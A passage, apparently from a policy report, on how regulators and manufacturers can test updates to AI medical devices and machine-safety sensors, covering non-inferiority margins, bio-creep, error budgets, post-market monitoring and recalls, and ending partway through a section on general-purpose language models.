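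This approach works because the monitor can measure speed and position independently of the model. When the learned part is the sensor that detects people, a monitor can check that the camera is on, that the image is sharp and that the software responds in time. It cannot check whether the camera has missed a person unless it has another way to detect people.

A laser scanner could stop the robot when a worker comes near, with a learned camera working alongside it. If the camera can only add stops to those the scanner triggers, a worker the camera misses still has the scanner's protection. If the camera can cancel a stop because it has classified the object as a box rather than a person, its mistakes can injure someone. Companies have good reason to want a camera that can cancel stops, since a robot that stops for every passing box is slow. But the camera then becomes part of the safety function,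 and it is difficult to produce evidence that a learned system is reliable enough for that role.

A second learned detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person one time in a million. If the second also misses 10% of the people the first misses, both miss the same person one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Two copies of the same model processing the same image would miss the same people, so the second copy would add no protection against such misses. A camera and a radar sensor are more likely to fail in different situations, but the manufacturer still has to measure how often they fail together.

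### Standards and certificates for learned safety functions

Two international reports cover parts of this problem. ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, deals with machine learning in the general risk assessment of machines. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, is the first to set out a basis for developing AI-based safety functions, according to IBF Solutions. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

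TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing or a monitor, to compensate for gaps in those standards. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also distinguishes uses by how directly the AI can affect safety, so the same kind of model may be acceptable as a planner behind a monitor but not as the only means of detecting people. The scheme is sensible, but a technical report contains no requirements that an assessor could enforce.

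ISO and IEC planned the TS 22440 series as the next step, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements, so the series would give manufacturers and notified bodies something more definite to check against. In the EU, presumption of conformity depends on harmonised standards or specifications that the Commission adopts, so the series would not provide it by itself. Manufacturers would also still need a very large amount of evidence when a learned detector is the only protection.

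Evidence about certified products is scarce. In April 2025 the standards bodies' representative told the European Commission's expert group that AI-based safety systems did not seem to be used in many machines. Notified bodies can issue certificates under the new Regulation before it applies, but manufacturers can use them only from 20 January 2027, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. So as of December 2026, no machine can be on sale under a certificate for items 5 or 6.

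Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. The European Commission says a manufacturer can get a supplementary certificate covering AI safety, cybersecurity or both. A certificate for a camera system may therefore cover the electronics, the learned detector or only a conventional monitor around the detector. A factory that wants to take down its fence will need to check which of these its certificate covers.

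## Can a series of acceptable updates make a product worse?

A product can get worse even if every update passes a properly run test. Most tests of updates permit a small loss in performance, and these losses can add up. Test results also depend partly on chance, so if a company tests enough versions, a bad one will eventually pass. Statisticians know both problems from drug trials, but they are more pressing for software because a company can retrain a model many times in the years it takes to develop one drug.

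### What a non-inferiority test shows

When a good treatment already exists, researchers often compare a new drug with the old one instead of a placebo. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes how American and European drug regulators want researchers to choose this margin. It should preserve part of the old drug's effect, typically at least half, and the loss should also be clinically acceptable. If these two principles give different margins, the narrower one applies.

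A software company can test an update the same way, as the hypothetical maker of the feeding-tube detector did. Every value in the 95% confidence interval for the difference between versions has to be better than the permitted loss.

This rule is easily confused with a much weaker one, which is to release an update unless the test detects harm. Suppose a company tests a retrained model on 50 patients with a collapsed lung. The old version finds 45 of them. The new one finds 2 that the old one missed but misses 5 that the old one found, so it finds 42. The confidence interval for the change runs from about −16 to +4 percentage points. The company can truthfully report no statistically significant loss, but the new version clearly fails the stricter rule with a margin of 3 points.

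Under the weaker rule, an update is also more likely to pass if the test is small, since small tests rarely detect anything. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update whose loss was slightly over the limit in one of 32 groups of cases. The weaker rule released it in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

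### How small losses add up

Suppose a product has a sensitivity of 90%, and a rule allows each new version to be up to 2 points worse than the last. The first update can lower sensitivity to 88%, the second to 86% and the tenth to 70%, all without breaking the rule. If each version must instead be within 2 points of the original, sensitivity can't fall below 88%.

The rule permits a total loss of up to 20 points, though a loss that large is unlikely. A version that is truly 2 points worse will rarely pass, because the company has to show that the loss is smaller than that. But a version that is 1 point worse can pass, and a larger test makes this more likely. If the two versions disagree on 9% of ill patients, it will pass a test with about 7,000 ill patients 80% of the time. Ten such updates would make the product 10 points worse, so collecting more data does not solve the problem.

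Comparing every update with the original has a different weakness, because the product can lose everything it has gained. Suppose good updates have raised sensitivity from 90% to 96%, and a run of bad ones follows. The table shows how far sensitivity can fall with a margin of 2 points.

| Each new version may be at most 2 points worse than | After one bad update | After many |
|---|---|---|
| The last version | 94% | No lower limit |
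| The original | 88% | 88% |
| Both of these | 94% | 88% |
| Every earlier version | 94% | 94% |

The FDA asks companies to compare each update with both the original and the previous version. With these margins, a product could still fall from 96% to 88% in four updates, though a company can prevent this by choosing stricter margins.

An absolute requirement also stops gradual decline, because it doesn't depend on any earlier version. The FDA's minimum AUC of 0.95 for software like GE's collapsed-lung detector works this way, as do the performance levels for machine safety functions.

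### How luck adds up

Suppose a company makes ten changes to a model, none of which improves it, and tests each one on new patients. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The chance that all ten changes fail is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so there is a 40% chance that the company accepts at least one. With an error rate of e and k independent tests, the general formula is:

chance of at least one wrong acceptance = 1 − (1 − e)^k

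For 50 changes, the chance is 92%. A useless change may do little direct harm, but hospitals have to install it, and it may cause new errors for some patients.

Companies can add to the problem by trying many candidates and testing only the one with the best score. That score is probably too high, because it partly reflects luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined what happens if developers accept any update that improves the score on the data they used to choose it. In five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the old model on separate data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with an apparent gain above 2 points.

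Sunaryono proposes choosing the update on one part of the data, judging it on another, and requiring the lower end of the estimated gain to exceed a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less overall. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero, but this result is less certain than the overall one because those tasks used old data from only six sources.

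### Bio-creep

Researchers call the gradual loss of effectiveness over a series of non-inferiority tests "bio-creep". In an example from *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, drug B is not much worse than drug A, and drug C is not much worse than drug B, but nobody has checked how much of drug A's benefit drug C retains. The article recommends basing the non-inferiority margin partly on drug A's original results against placebo. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of the same risk when researchers test each generation of stents or heart valves only against the previous one.

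In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether a series of acceptable updates could make medical software worse. The FDA had just proposed letting companies release planned updates under an approved protocol, but had not specified how to decide which updates pass. The researchers simulated a program that gives yes-or-no answers and a developer who keeps proposing new versions. To pass a comparison, a version had to be better in sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 percentage points worse in the other.

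In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Every step looked acceptable, but both measures fell over time. A well-meaning developer could produce such a series by, for example, repeatedly making the model simpler or cheaper. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between worse and better. In a third, the developer retrained the same model on a growing amount of data, so most proposals were improvements.

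The table shows the sensitivity of the approved version, in percent. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Approval policy | Steadily worse proposals (at the end) | Rising and falling proposals (at the end) | Growing data (average over the period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
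| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| The same, but proven improvements add to the budget | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

Comparing updates only with the last version led to bio-creep in the first simulation, where the product lost about 7 points. Comparing them only with the original prevented that but did badly in the second simulation, because the policy kept approving versions that lost earlier gains. The two policies with an error budget did well in both.

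An error budget limits the total risk of bad approvals over a series of tests. In the simpler of the two policies, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points could not exceed 0.2. Each new test uses up part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test leaves the window. The other policy also enlarges the budget when the developer proves that a version is superior, so a company with a good record can get more updates approved.

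The main drawback of this protection was delay. When the data grew, every policy that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of about 95%, but the stricter ones took longer to reach it. When the developer proposed a version 4 points better each time, the simpler budget policy averaged 75.3% over the period, while the policy of comparing each version with the last averaged 77.1%. That delay seems acceptable for most diagnostic software. It would be harder to accept if an update fixed a dangerous fault, which a company should be able to correct by a faster route.

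The budget works only within the window, because without a window it would eventually run out and block good updates too. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore suggested that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

For most of the work, they also assumed that patients and data stay the same. When they simulated a population in which bad versions looked good at certain times, the simpler budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still control errors when the data shift. All of these results come from simulations, so they show that bio-creep can happen and which rules prevent it, but not how common it is among real products.

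### Why a test set wears out

New test patients are expensive, so a company may want to test every update on the same images. Hiding the images from the engineers does not make this safe, because each result still gives them some information about the test set. Suppose a model is already as good as it can be, and the engineers make random changes to it. A few changes pass because they happen to suit the patients in the test, and the engineers build on them. After enough rounds, the model fits the peculiarities of those patients.

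*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a developer. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA. The developer tried 50 changes to an ideal model on a test set of 100 patients and learned only whether each change had passed. It deliberately searched for changes that suited the test set, and each test was allowed a 10% error rate. In 75% of the simulations, the developer got at least one inferior version approved. By the end, the test results suggested that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

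Making each test stricter can correct for this, but the tests must be much stricter to be safe. The second version a developer tries depends on whether the first passed, and the third depends on both earlier results. With 15 tests, the number of possible versions doubles from 1 at the first test to 16,384 at the last, for a total of 32,767. The simplest safe method divides the permitted error rate by 32,767.

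The 2022 study describes two ways to reject fewer good updates. When an update passes, its share of the error budget goes to later tests. The developer can also describe in advance exactly how it would update the model if it received no test results. The closer the real updates stay to that description, the smaller the correction. In a simulation with 800 test patients and 15 tests, the simple method approved an average of two updates and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while the best new method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. On intensive-care data, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller.

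A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would suit this approach well, since the company already has to describe its retraining before it starts.

### Fresh data, error budgets and restricted access

The simplest remedy for a worn-out test set is to test each update on new patients. Labelling them is often the expensive part, and *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) shows how to do it with fewer labels. If both versions give the same answer for a patient, they are either both right or both wrong, so the patient cannot affect the difference in accuracy. Experts need to label only the patients on whom the versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 X-rays, experts label 300 instead of all 10,000.

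The share of disagreements also limits how much accuracy can change, and it can be measured without labelling any images. If two versions disagree on 1% of patients, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 point. Sensitivity could have fallen much further. If 4% of patients are ill, that 1% could be a quarter of them, which would allow a fall of 25 points. The method doesn't work for measures that use a model's confidence scores, such as calibration.

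Even when each update is tested on fresh data, the chance of approving a bad one by luck grows with the number of updates. The company therefore also needs an error budget, which limits the total risk. The easiest way to divide it is equally among the updates. A company that plans ten updates and accepts a 5% risk of ever releasing a bad one can test each at an error rate of 0.5%. Each test then needs almost twice as many patients as a single test at 5%.

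If the number of updates is unknown, the shares can shrink over time. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use shares that follow this rule, where r is the number of the update:

share for update r = total budget × 6 / (π² × r²)

With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. The later tests are stricter but still feasible. The tenth test needs about two and a half times as many patients as the first to have the same chance of passing a good update.

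Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI data-analysis programs that another AI model kept revising. One judged whether a test drug reaches the bloodstream as the original does, and the other whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. The programs were supposed to give a false positive at most 5% of the time. Without checks on the updates, the rate reached 9.8% in one case and 18.3% in the other. With the method, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the programs kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with the best valid updates. The budget rule would also work for medical devices, but it would be more burdensome there, because the researchers could simulate as much new test data as they needed and a maker of X-ray software can't.

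Restricted access means that someone outside the development team holds the test data, runs each version and reveals as little as possible about the results. The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data "sequestered" from developers but lets them hold the data themselves. A procedure that combines the three remedies, partly based on one from Zhang and colleagues, could work as follows:

1. Before development starts, the company fixes the margins, the patient groups it will check and the total error budget.
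2. The engineers compare candidates on development data only, then choose one and stop changing it.
3. A separate team runs the candidate and the current version on the same new patients.
4. The team applies this update's share of the error budget and tells the engineers only whether the candidate passed.
5. If it failed, the current version stays in use. A repaired candidate counts as a new attempt, with new patients and the next share of the budget.

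The second step matters because testing many candidates can let a harmful one pass an otherwise strict test. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and released any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error rate among the candidates reduced this to 3%.

The main drawback is that engineers who learn only that an update failed can't tell what to fix. A company could give them the full results of a failed test if it then moved the test patients' data into the development data and never used it for testing again.

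### A better average can hide harm

An update can pass all these tests on average and still harm some patients. Suppose that, of 1,000 ill patients, 900 are adults under 80 and 100 are older, and that a product finds 90% of each group. An update raises sensitivity to 92% in the younger group but lowers it to 80% in the older one. The new version finds 908 patients instead of 900, but it misses 20 older patients instead of 10.

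The company can prevent this by setting a margin for each important group and requiring the update to pass in all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the company does not have to make each test stricter, because a harmful update would have to pass the test in the very group it harms. But good updates will fail more often. If an update has a 90% chance of passing in each of eight groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 43% chance of passing in all eight. In the researchers' experiments with images of digits, the tests were too small, and the procedure kept the old model every time. A company with few patients from small groups therefore has to choose between blocking most updates and accepting wide margins for those groups.

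Even within one group, a new version can be right more often and still misclassify cases that the old one got right. Machine-learning researchers call these cases "negative flips" (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025). They are most likely when a model has to learn additional categories, which could be a problem for a product like Eye2Gene that has to cover more and more genes.

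New errors can do more harm than old ones because users have adapted to the old ones. A radiologist may have learned that a program often misses small lung collapses behind the collarbone but reliably finds large ones. If an update reverses this, the radiologist will keep checking the wrong places, at least for a while, even if the program's average accuracy is the same or better.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of open language models, such as the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3, for signals that could predict which cases the old version got right and the new one would get wrong. These new errors were not simply the cases that were hardest for the old model or where it was least confident, and no single signal worked best for every kind of task. Medical image models may behave differently, but a company shouldn't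 assume that new errors will be confined to difficult cases. It is safer to run both versions on the same patients, have a clinician review every new miss, and tell users about any pattern.

### When do small changes add up to a new product?

In its guidance on change plans, the FDA addresses many of these problems, but mostly by asking the company how it will handle them. Besides the two comparisons and the assessment of all planned changes together, the FDA asks which high-risk subgroups need testing. It doesn't require an error budget across updates or a count of new errors, though a company could include both in its plan.

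The "original" version can also change. The FDA treats the device without any of the plan's modifications as the original. If a company later gets clearance for an updated device together with a new plan, that device presumably becomes the original for the next series of updates. The FDA should notice a loss of performance when it reviews the updated device, but the lower limit on performance could still fall a little with each submission.

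For changes outside a plan, the company compares the device with the last version the FDA cleared. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016), summarising the agency's draft rules, said the company has to do this each time it makes a change, and consider the combined effect of all changes since that version. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, similarly describes the guidance on software changes as requiring a new 510(k) if the combined effect crosses the threshold, even if no single change does. This rule is sound, but it depends on the company adding up its own changes. The threshold is also a matter of judgement, because it is whether the changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop strongly agreed that cumulative change needs explicit consideration, but they did not agree on when a product becomes "new".

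It would be better to decide by how much the current version differs from the last one that outside assessors examined in full than by the number of updates, since one retraining can change a product more than ten corrections to its menus. Once a year, the company could run both versions on data from the same recent patients and report the difference in performance for each important group and the share of patients who get a different answer.

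The share of different answers matters even if performance has not changed. Suppose both versions have a sensitivity of 90% but disagree on 12% of ill patients. Each then finds 6% of ill patients whom the other misses, so the assessed version would have found more than half of the patients the current version misses. A study of how doctors worked with the assessed version would be weak evidence for the current one. It would be reasonable to require a full review when the share of different answers exceeds a limit set at the first approval, or when performance in any important group has fallen by more than the margin. In the EU, a certificate lasts at most five years, so the notified body could at least make this comparison at each renewal.

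## Does monitoring after release catch failures?

Monitoring after release is fairly good at catching visible failures, such as a crash or many false alarms. It is much worse at catching a slow loss of accuracy, because no single patient's result reveals it. To detect it, someone has to compare the software's results with the true diagnoses of many patients, which takes time and money.

### What manufacturers must do

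The MDR requires post-market surveillance, meaning that manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. Each manufacturer writes a plan with indicators and threshold values for checking that the benefits still outweigh the risks, but the MDR doesn't set those values. Great Britain has had similar rules since June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's.

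US rules rely more on reports of individual events. A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*).

| | EU and Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance plan | Every device | No general requirement, but the FDA can order surveillance of some devices |
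| Incident reports | 15 days for a serious incident, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious threat to public health | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| Periodic safety reports | Every year for classes IIb and III, every two years for class IIa | Usually every year for devices with premarket approval, none for most 510(k) devices |
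| Corrective action | Inform the regulator and warn users | Inform the FDA within 10 working days if the action reduces a risk to health |

Most AI devices are cleared through the 510(k) pathway, so their makers don't have to send the FDA regular reports on accuracy. They must still collect feedback and handle complaints under the quality system rules. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions.

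The MDR's reporting rules could catch a slow decline in a device's performance, but only if somebody notices the incidents and counts them. Under the MDR, a deterioration in performance is an incident, and manufacturers must report a significant rise in the frequency of even minor incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks.

### Why a slow decline produces no reports

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses one ill patient in ten. Nobody calls those misses malfunctions, because the expected rate is on the label. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the detector misses two in ten, but each miss looks just like the earlier ones.

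Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but someone has to look at all 100 together to see this.

Doctors may also ignore an unhelpful program rather than report it. The better a program has worked, the less closely its users may check it. The MHRA warns that human oversight can weaken in this way over a device's life, so manufacturers shouldn't treat oversight as a fixed safeguard.

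### What adverse-event reports and recalls show

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events, from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies microorganisms and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so the counts don't show that these are the worst products.

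The categories are unreliable too. Two reports were classified as deaths, but there was no sign in either case that the device was involved. Some reports classified as malfunctions of the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Location matters because a device's accuracy can differ between hospitals.

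Recalls are better evidence that something was wrong. In the United States the word also covers repairs, so a company can "recall" a program by sending out a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) compared the FDA's list of 950 AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement (109 events).

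Of the 182 events, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% could be inflated because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. In the study's survival analysis, which allows for this, 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so the first year accounted for a similar share, about two fifths, of the five-year risk.

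Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The study counted each combination of a device and a recall number as one event, so a single fault could count several times. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The link between weak evidence and recalls is plausible but less certain than the earlier study suggests.

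Recalls that come so early are probably caused more often by faults present at release than by gradual drift. They are little help in estimating how many declines go unnoticed. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their figures would not include a decline that a manufacturer found and fixed in a routine update.

### Two models whose performance changed in use

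In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis-warning model made by the software company Epic. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model relied on. The model was decision-support software that had not gone through FDA review, but a cleared device could fail for the same reason. Staff noticed the problem because the model raised so many spurious alerts. If it had begun to miss patients with sepsis instead, it would have raised fewer alerts and staff would probably have complained less.

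Octopath, a program for analysing tissue slides that took part in the MHRA's AI Airlock, is a less clear case. Its sensitivity was about 91% overall but varied notably from week to week. The programme report attributes this variation to changes in the patients, though chance can also produce such swings. With 50 cases a week, a constant sensitivity of 91% would give weekly results from about 83% to 99%.

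### A monitoring scheme, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses a program that flags chest X-rays for possible lung cancer. It examines 1,500 patients a month, five of whom have cancer, and the program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. A full monitoring scheme would have six steps:

1. Watch the inputs. Software compares the brightness of the images, the types of scanner and the patients' ages with those in a reference period. This can reveal a scanner update within a day, but many changes in the inputs are harmless.
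2. Watch the outputs. The hospital tracks the share of X-rays that the program flags or rejects, and how often radiologists disagree with it.
3. Obtain the true outcomes. The hospital links its X-rays to later scans, biopsies and cancer registries, including those of patients whom the program did not flag.
4. Set alarm limits. The company and the hospital decide in advance how many missed cancers will trigger an investigation.
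5. Investigate. Engineers and doctors check whether the cause is the model, the scanner, the patients, the staff or an error in the outcome data.
6. Act. The hospital or the company changes a threshold, restricts the program's use, returns to an earlier version or withdraws the program.

The first two steps take little time or money, but they can miss the most important failure, a drop in sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 90%, the program flags about 154.0 X-rays a month, nearly all of them false alarms. At 80%, it flags 153.5. The monthly total typically varies by about 12 by chance, so nobody would notice the difference.

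The third step is the hardest. If the hospital follows up only the patients the program flagged, it learns how many flags were right but nothing about the cancers the program missed. Asking radiologists to reread unflagged X-rays would be very slow, since only about one in 2,700 contains a missed cancer. The hospital can use a registry to find these patients without rereading, but only after another doctor has diagnosed them.

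Alarm limits also involve a compromise. The MHRA recommends thresholds that are clinically meaningful, not only statistically detectable. A trivial change in brightness will be statistically significant across 100,000 images, but a serious loss of sensitivity may not be if it is measured on only a few dozen cancers. The developers of Eye2Gene have found that even the true outcome can be uncertain in rare diseases.

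### How long does it take to notice a drop?

Suppose the program's sensitivity suddenly falls from 90% to 80%. The hospital groups its confirmed cancers into batches of 79 and investigates if the program missed 13 or more in a batch. It should expect about 8 misses at the old sensitivity and 16 at the new one. This limit gives a false alarm in about 5% of batches when nothing is wrong and catches the drop in 82% of batches when it has happened. (A hospital with 40 such programs would therefore get about two false alarms per round.)

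With five cancers a month, 79 cases take about 16 months to collect. If a missed cancer takes six months to appear in the records, the alarm comes after 22 months at the earliest. By then, the program has missed 11 cancers that it would previously have found. The first batch also has an 18% chance of not triggering the alarm, in which case the hospital waits another 16 months.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results, if the drop affects all of them equally.

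| Hospitals in the pool | Months to collect 79 cancers | Months until the alarm | Extra missed cancers per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 22 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3 |

Pooling data from ten hospitals instead of one helps a great deal, but going from ten to 100 hardly helps because the six-month wait for outcomes remains. Pooling can also hide a local fault. If sensitivity falls to 80% in only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure drops from 90% to 89%, and a batch has only a 9% chance of triggering the alarm, not much higher than when nothing is wrong. A pooled scheme therefore also has to check each hospital separately, which brings back the problem of small numbers.

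Small patient groups have the same problem. If a group accounts for a tenth of the hospital's cancers, collecting 79 cases from it would take 13 years. A smaller drop in sensitivity is also harder to catch. If it fell to 85%, a batch would trigger the alarm only about 40% of the time.

The delay is much shorter for conditions that are common and quickly confirmed. If 4% of the same hospital's patients had a collapsed lung, radiologists' reports would supply 79 cases in about six weeks. A radiologist who trusts the program may miss the same cases it does, but the reports are still good enough to reveal many faults.

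### Switching back or switching off

If an update caused the decline, the company can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. This works only if the company has kept the old version and that version still runs on the hospital's current systems. The MHRA wants guidance on change plans to cover rollback. It also suggests that manufacturers specify which monitoring results would allow, pause or stop a planned change.

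Rolling back to the previous version does not help if the problem comes from a change outside the model. After a scanner update like the one in the mammography case, the previous version would receive the same altered images and might do worse. The hospital then has to adjust the threshold, undo the scanner update or stop using the program until the company has a tested fix. If it stops, patients lose whatever benefit the program still provided, so switching it off at every alarm is not necessarily safer.

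Someone at the hospital must also have the authority to act when a tool fails. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American health care safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes three decisions: overriding a single result, suspending the program across a unit, and bringing it back into use. If a hospital has not assigned these decisions, it could lose days to discussion after an alarm that already took 22 months to arrive.

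### Who should do the monitoring?

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) asks how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It notes that the usual retrospective tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The request asks which measures and data sources people use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they respond when performance falls. It states that it does not propose any policy.

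The agency received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive, and commenters disagreed mainly about who should do the monitoring. Manufacturers argued that existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade association AdvaMed, which opposed new frameworks for AI and pointed to companies' existing quality systems. Another association, the MDMA, listed the relevant duties, such as monitoring feedback and handling complaints, and suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after release.

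Hospitals want manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a "black box", and that some, particularly rural ones, lack the staff and money for continuous monitoring. It suggests that the FDA require anything from periodic retesting to constant surveillance, depending on the device's risk. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

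Patients asked for openness and broader measures of harm. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion, which the usual measures rarely include.

The manufacturers are right that one scheme can't suit every product. A program that reduces noise in a scan, for example, hardly needs a link to a cancer registry. But complaint handling is a poor way to find a slow decline in performance, because it starts only when somebody notices a problem. The suggestion about locked models is also weak, since drift affects them too.

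Each side would also save money if the other did the work. A manufacturer can combine data from all its customers and knows the model best, but it has a financial reason not to find a fault that would lead to a recall. A hospital knows its patients' outcomes and can switch the program off, but it usually sees too few cases to detect a decline in performance quickly. If manufacturers have to pay, they will probably pass at least some of the cost on to hospitals.

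A regulator could compel both sides to share data, but it would need staff to analyse the data, and bad results might reflect poorly on its own decision to authorise the product. An independent body would have less reason to hide a fault. It could also hold data shared across institutions, a practice the American Medical Informatics Association supports (*Washington Download*, 2025). But it would need funding and could not order a recall.

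Dividing the monitoring is probably most sensible. Manufacturers would pay for it and track inputs and outputs, hospitals would supply the outcomes, and an independent body would calculate the accuracy and send the results to both the regulator and the manufacturer. This would cost more than complaint handling, so it makes sense mainly for products whose errors can seriously harm patients and are hard to notice.

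ECRI (2026) announced in December 2026 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI has also extended its device-problem reporting network to cover AI.

The project will show whether pooled monitoring is practical, but the hospitals that join may be better staffed than average, and so more likely to notice problems anyway. The project also leaves manufacturers' duties unchanged. The FDA's other work on the subject is still at the consultation and drafting stage. The FDA (2026) asked about monitoring after release in an August discussion paper on generative AI devices, and Taylor reports that draft guidance on such devices is among the agency's priorities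 for the year to September 2027.

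## Can these methods be used for general-purpose AI models?

Device approval relies on a narrow intended purpose, answers that testers can mark as right or wrong, a version the manufacturer controls, and changes it can list in advance. GE's feeding-tube detector meets all four conditions. People can ask a general-purpose language model almost anything, so it doesn't meet all four, but a manufacturer that builds a device around one can restore some of the missing conditions.

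| What approval relies on | GE's feeding-tube detector | A device built on a supplier's language model | The language model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Yes | Yes, if the device keeps users to the task | No |
| Right answers | Experts mark each image | For some tasks | For a small share of its uses |
| Control of the version | GE | Partly the supplier | The developer, unless it has published the weights |
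| Changes listed in advance | Possible | Possible for instructions and filters, hard for a new model | Hard, because new abilities may be a surprise |

The FDA raised these difficulties in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). The paper is not draft guidance or a change of policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

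### Keeping a language model to one task

A manufacturer can put a narrow purpose on any label, but the software also has to keep to it. Suppose a chatbot is meant only to explain how to prepare for a colonoscopy, but has a 0.5% chance of straying into other medical advice at each turn of a conversation. A test with single questions would show a failure rate of 0.5%. Over 20 turns, the chance of straying at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or nearly 10%, and it may be higher with users who push for an answer.

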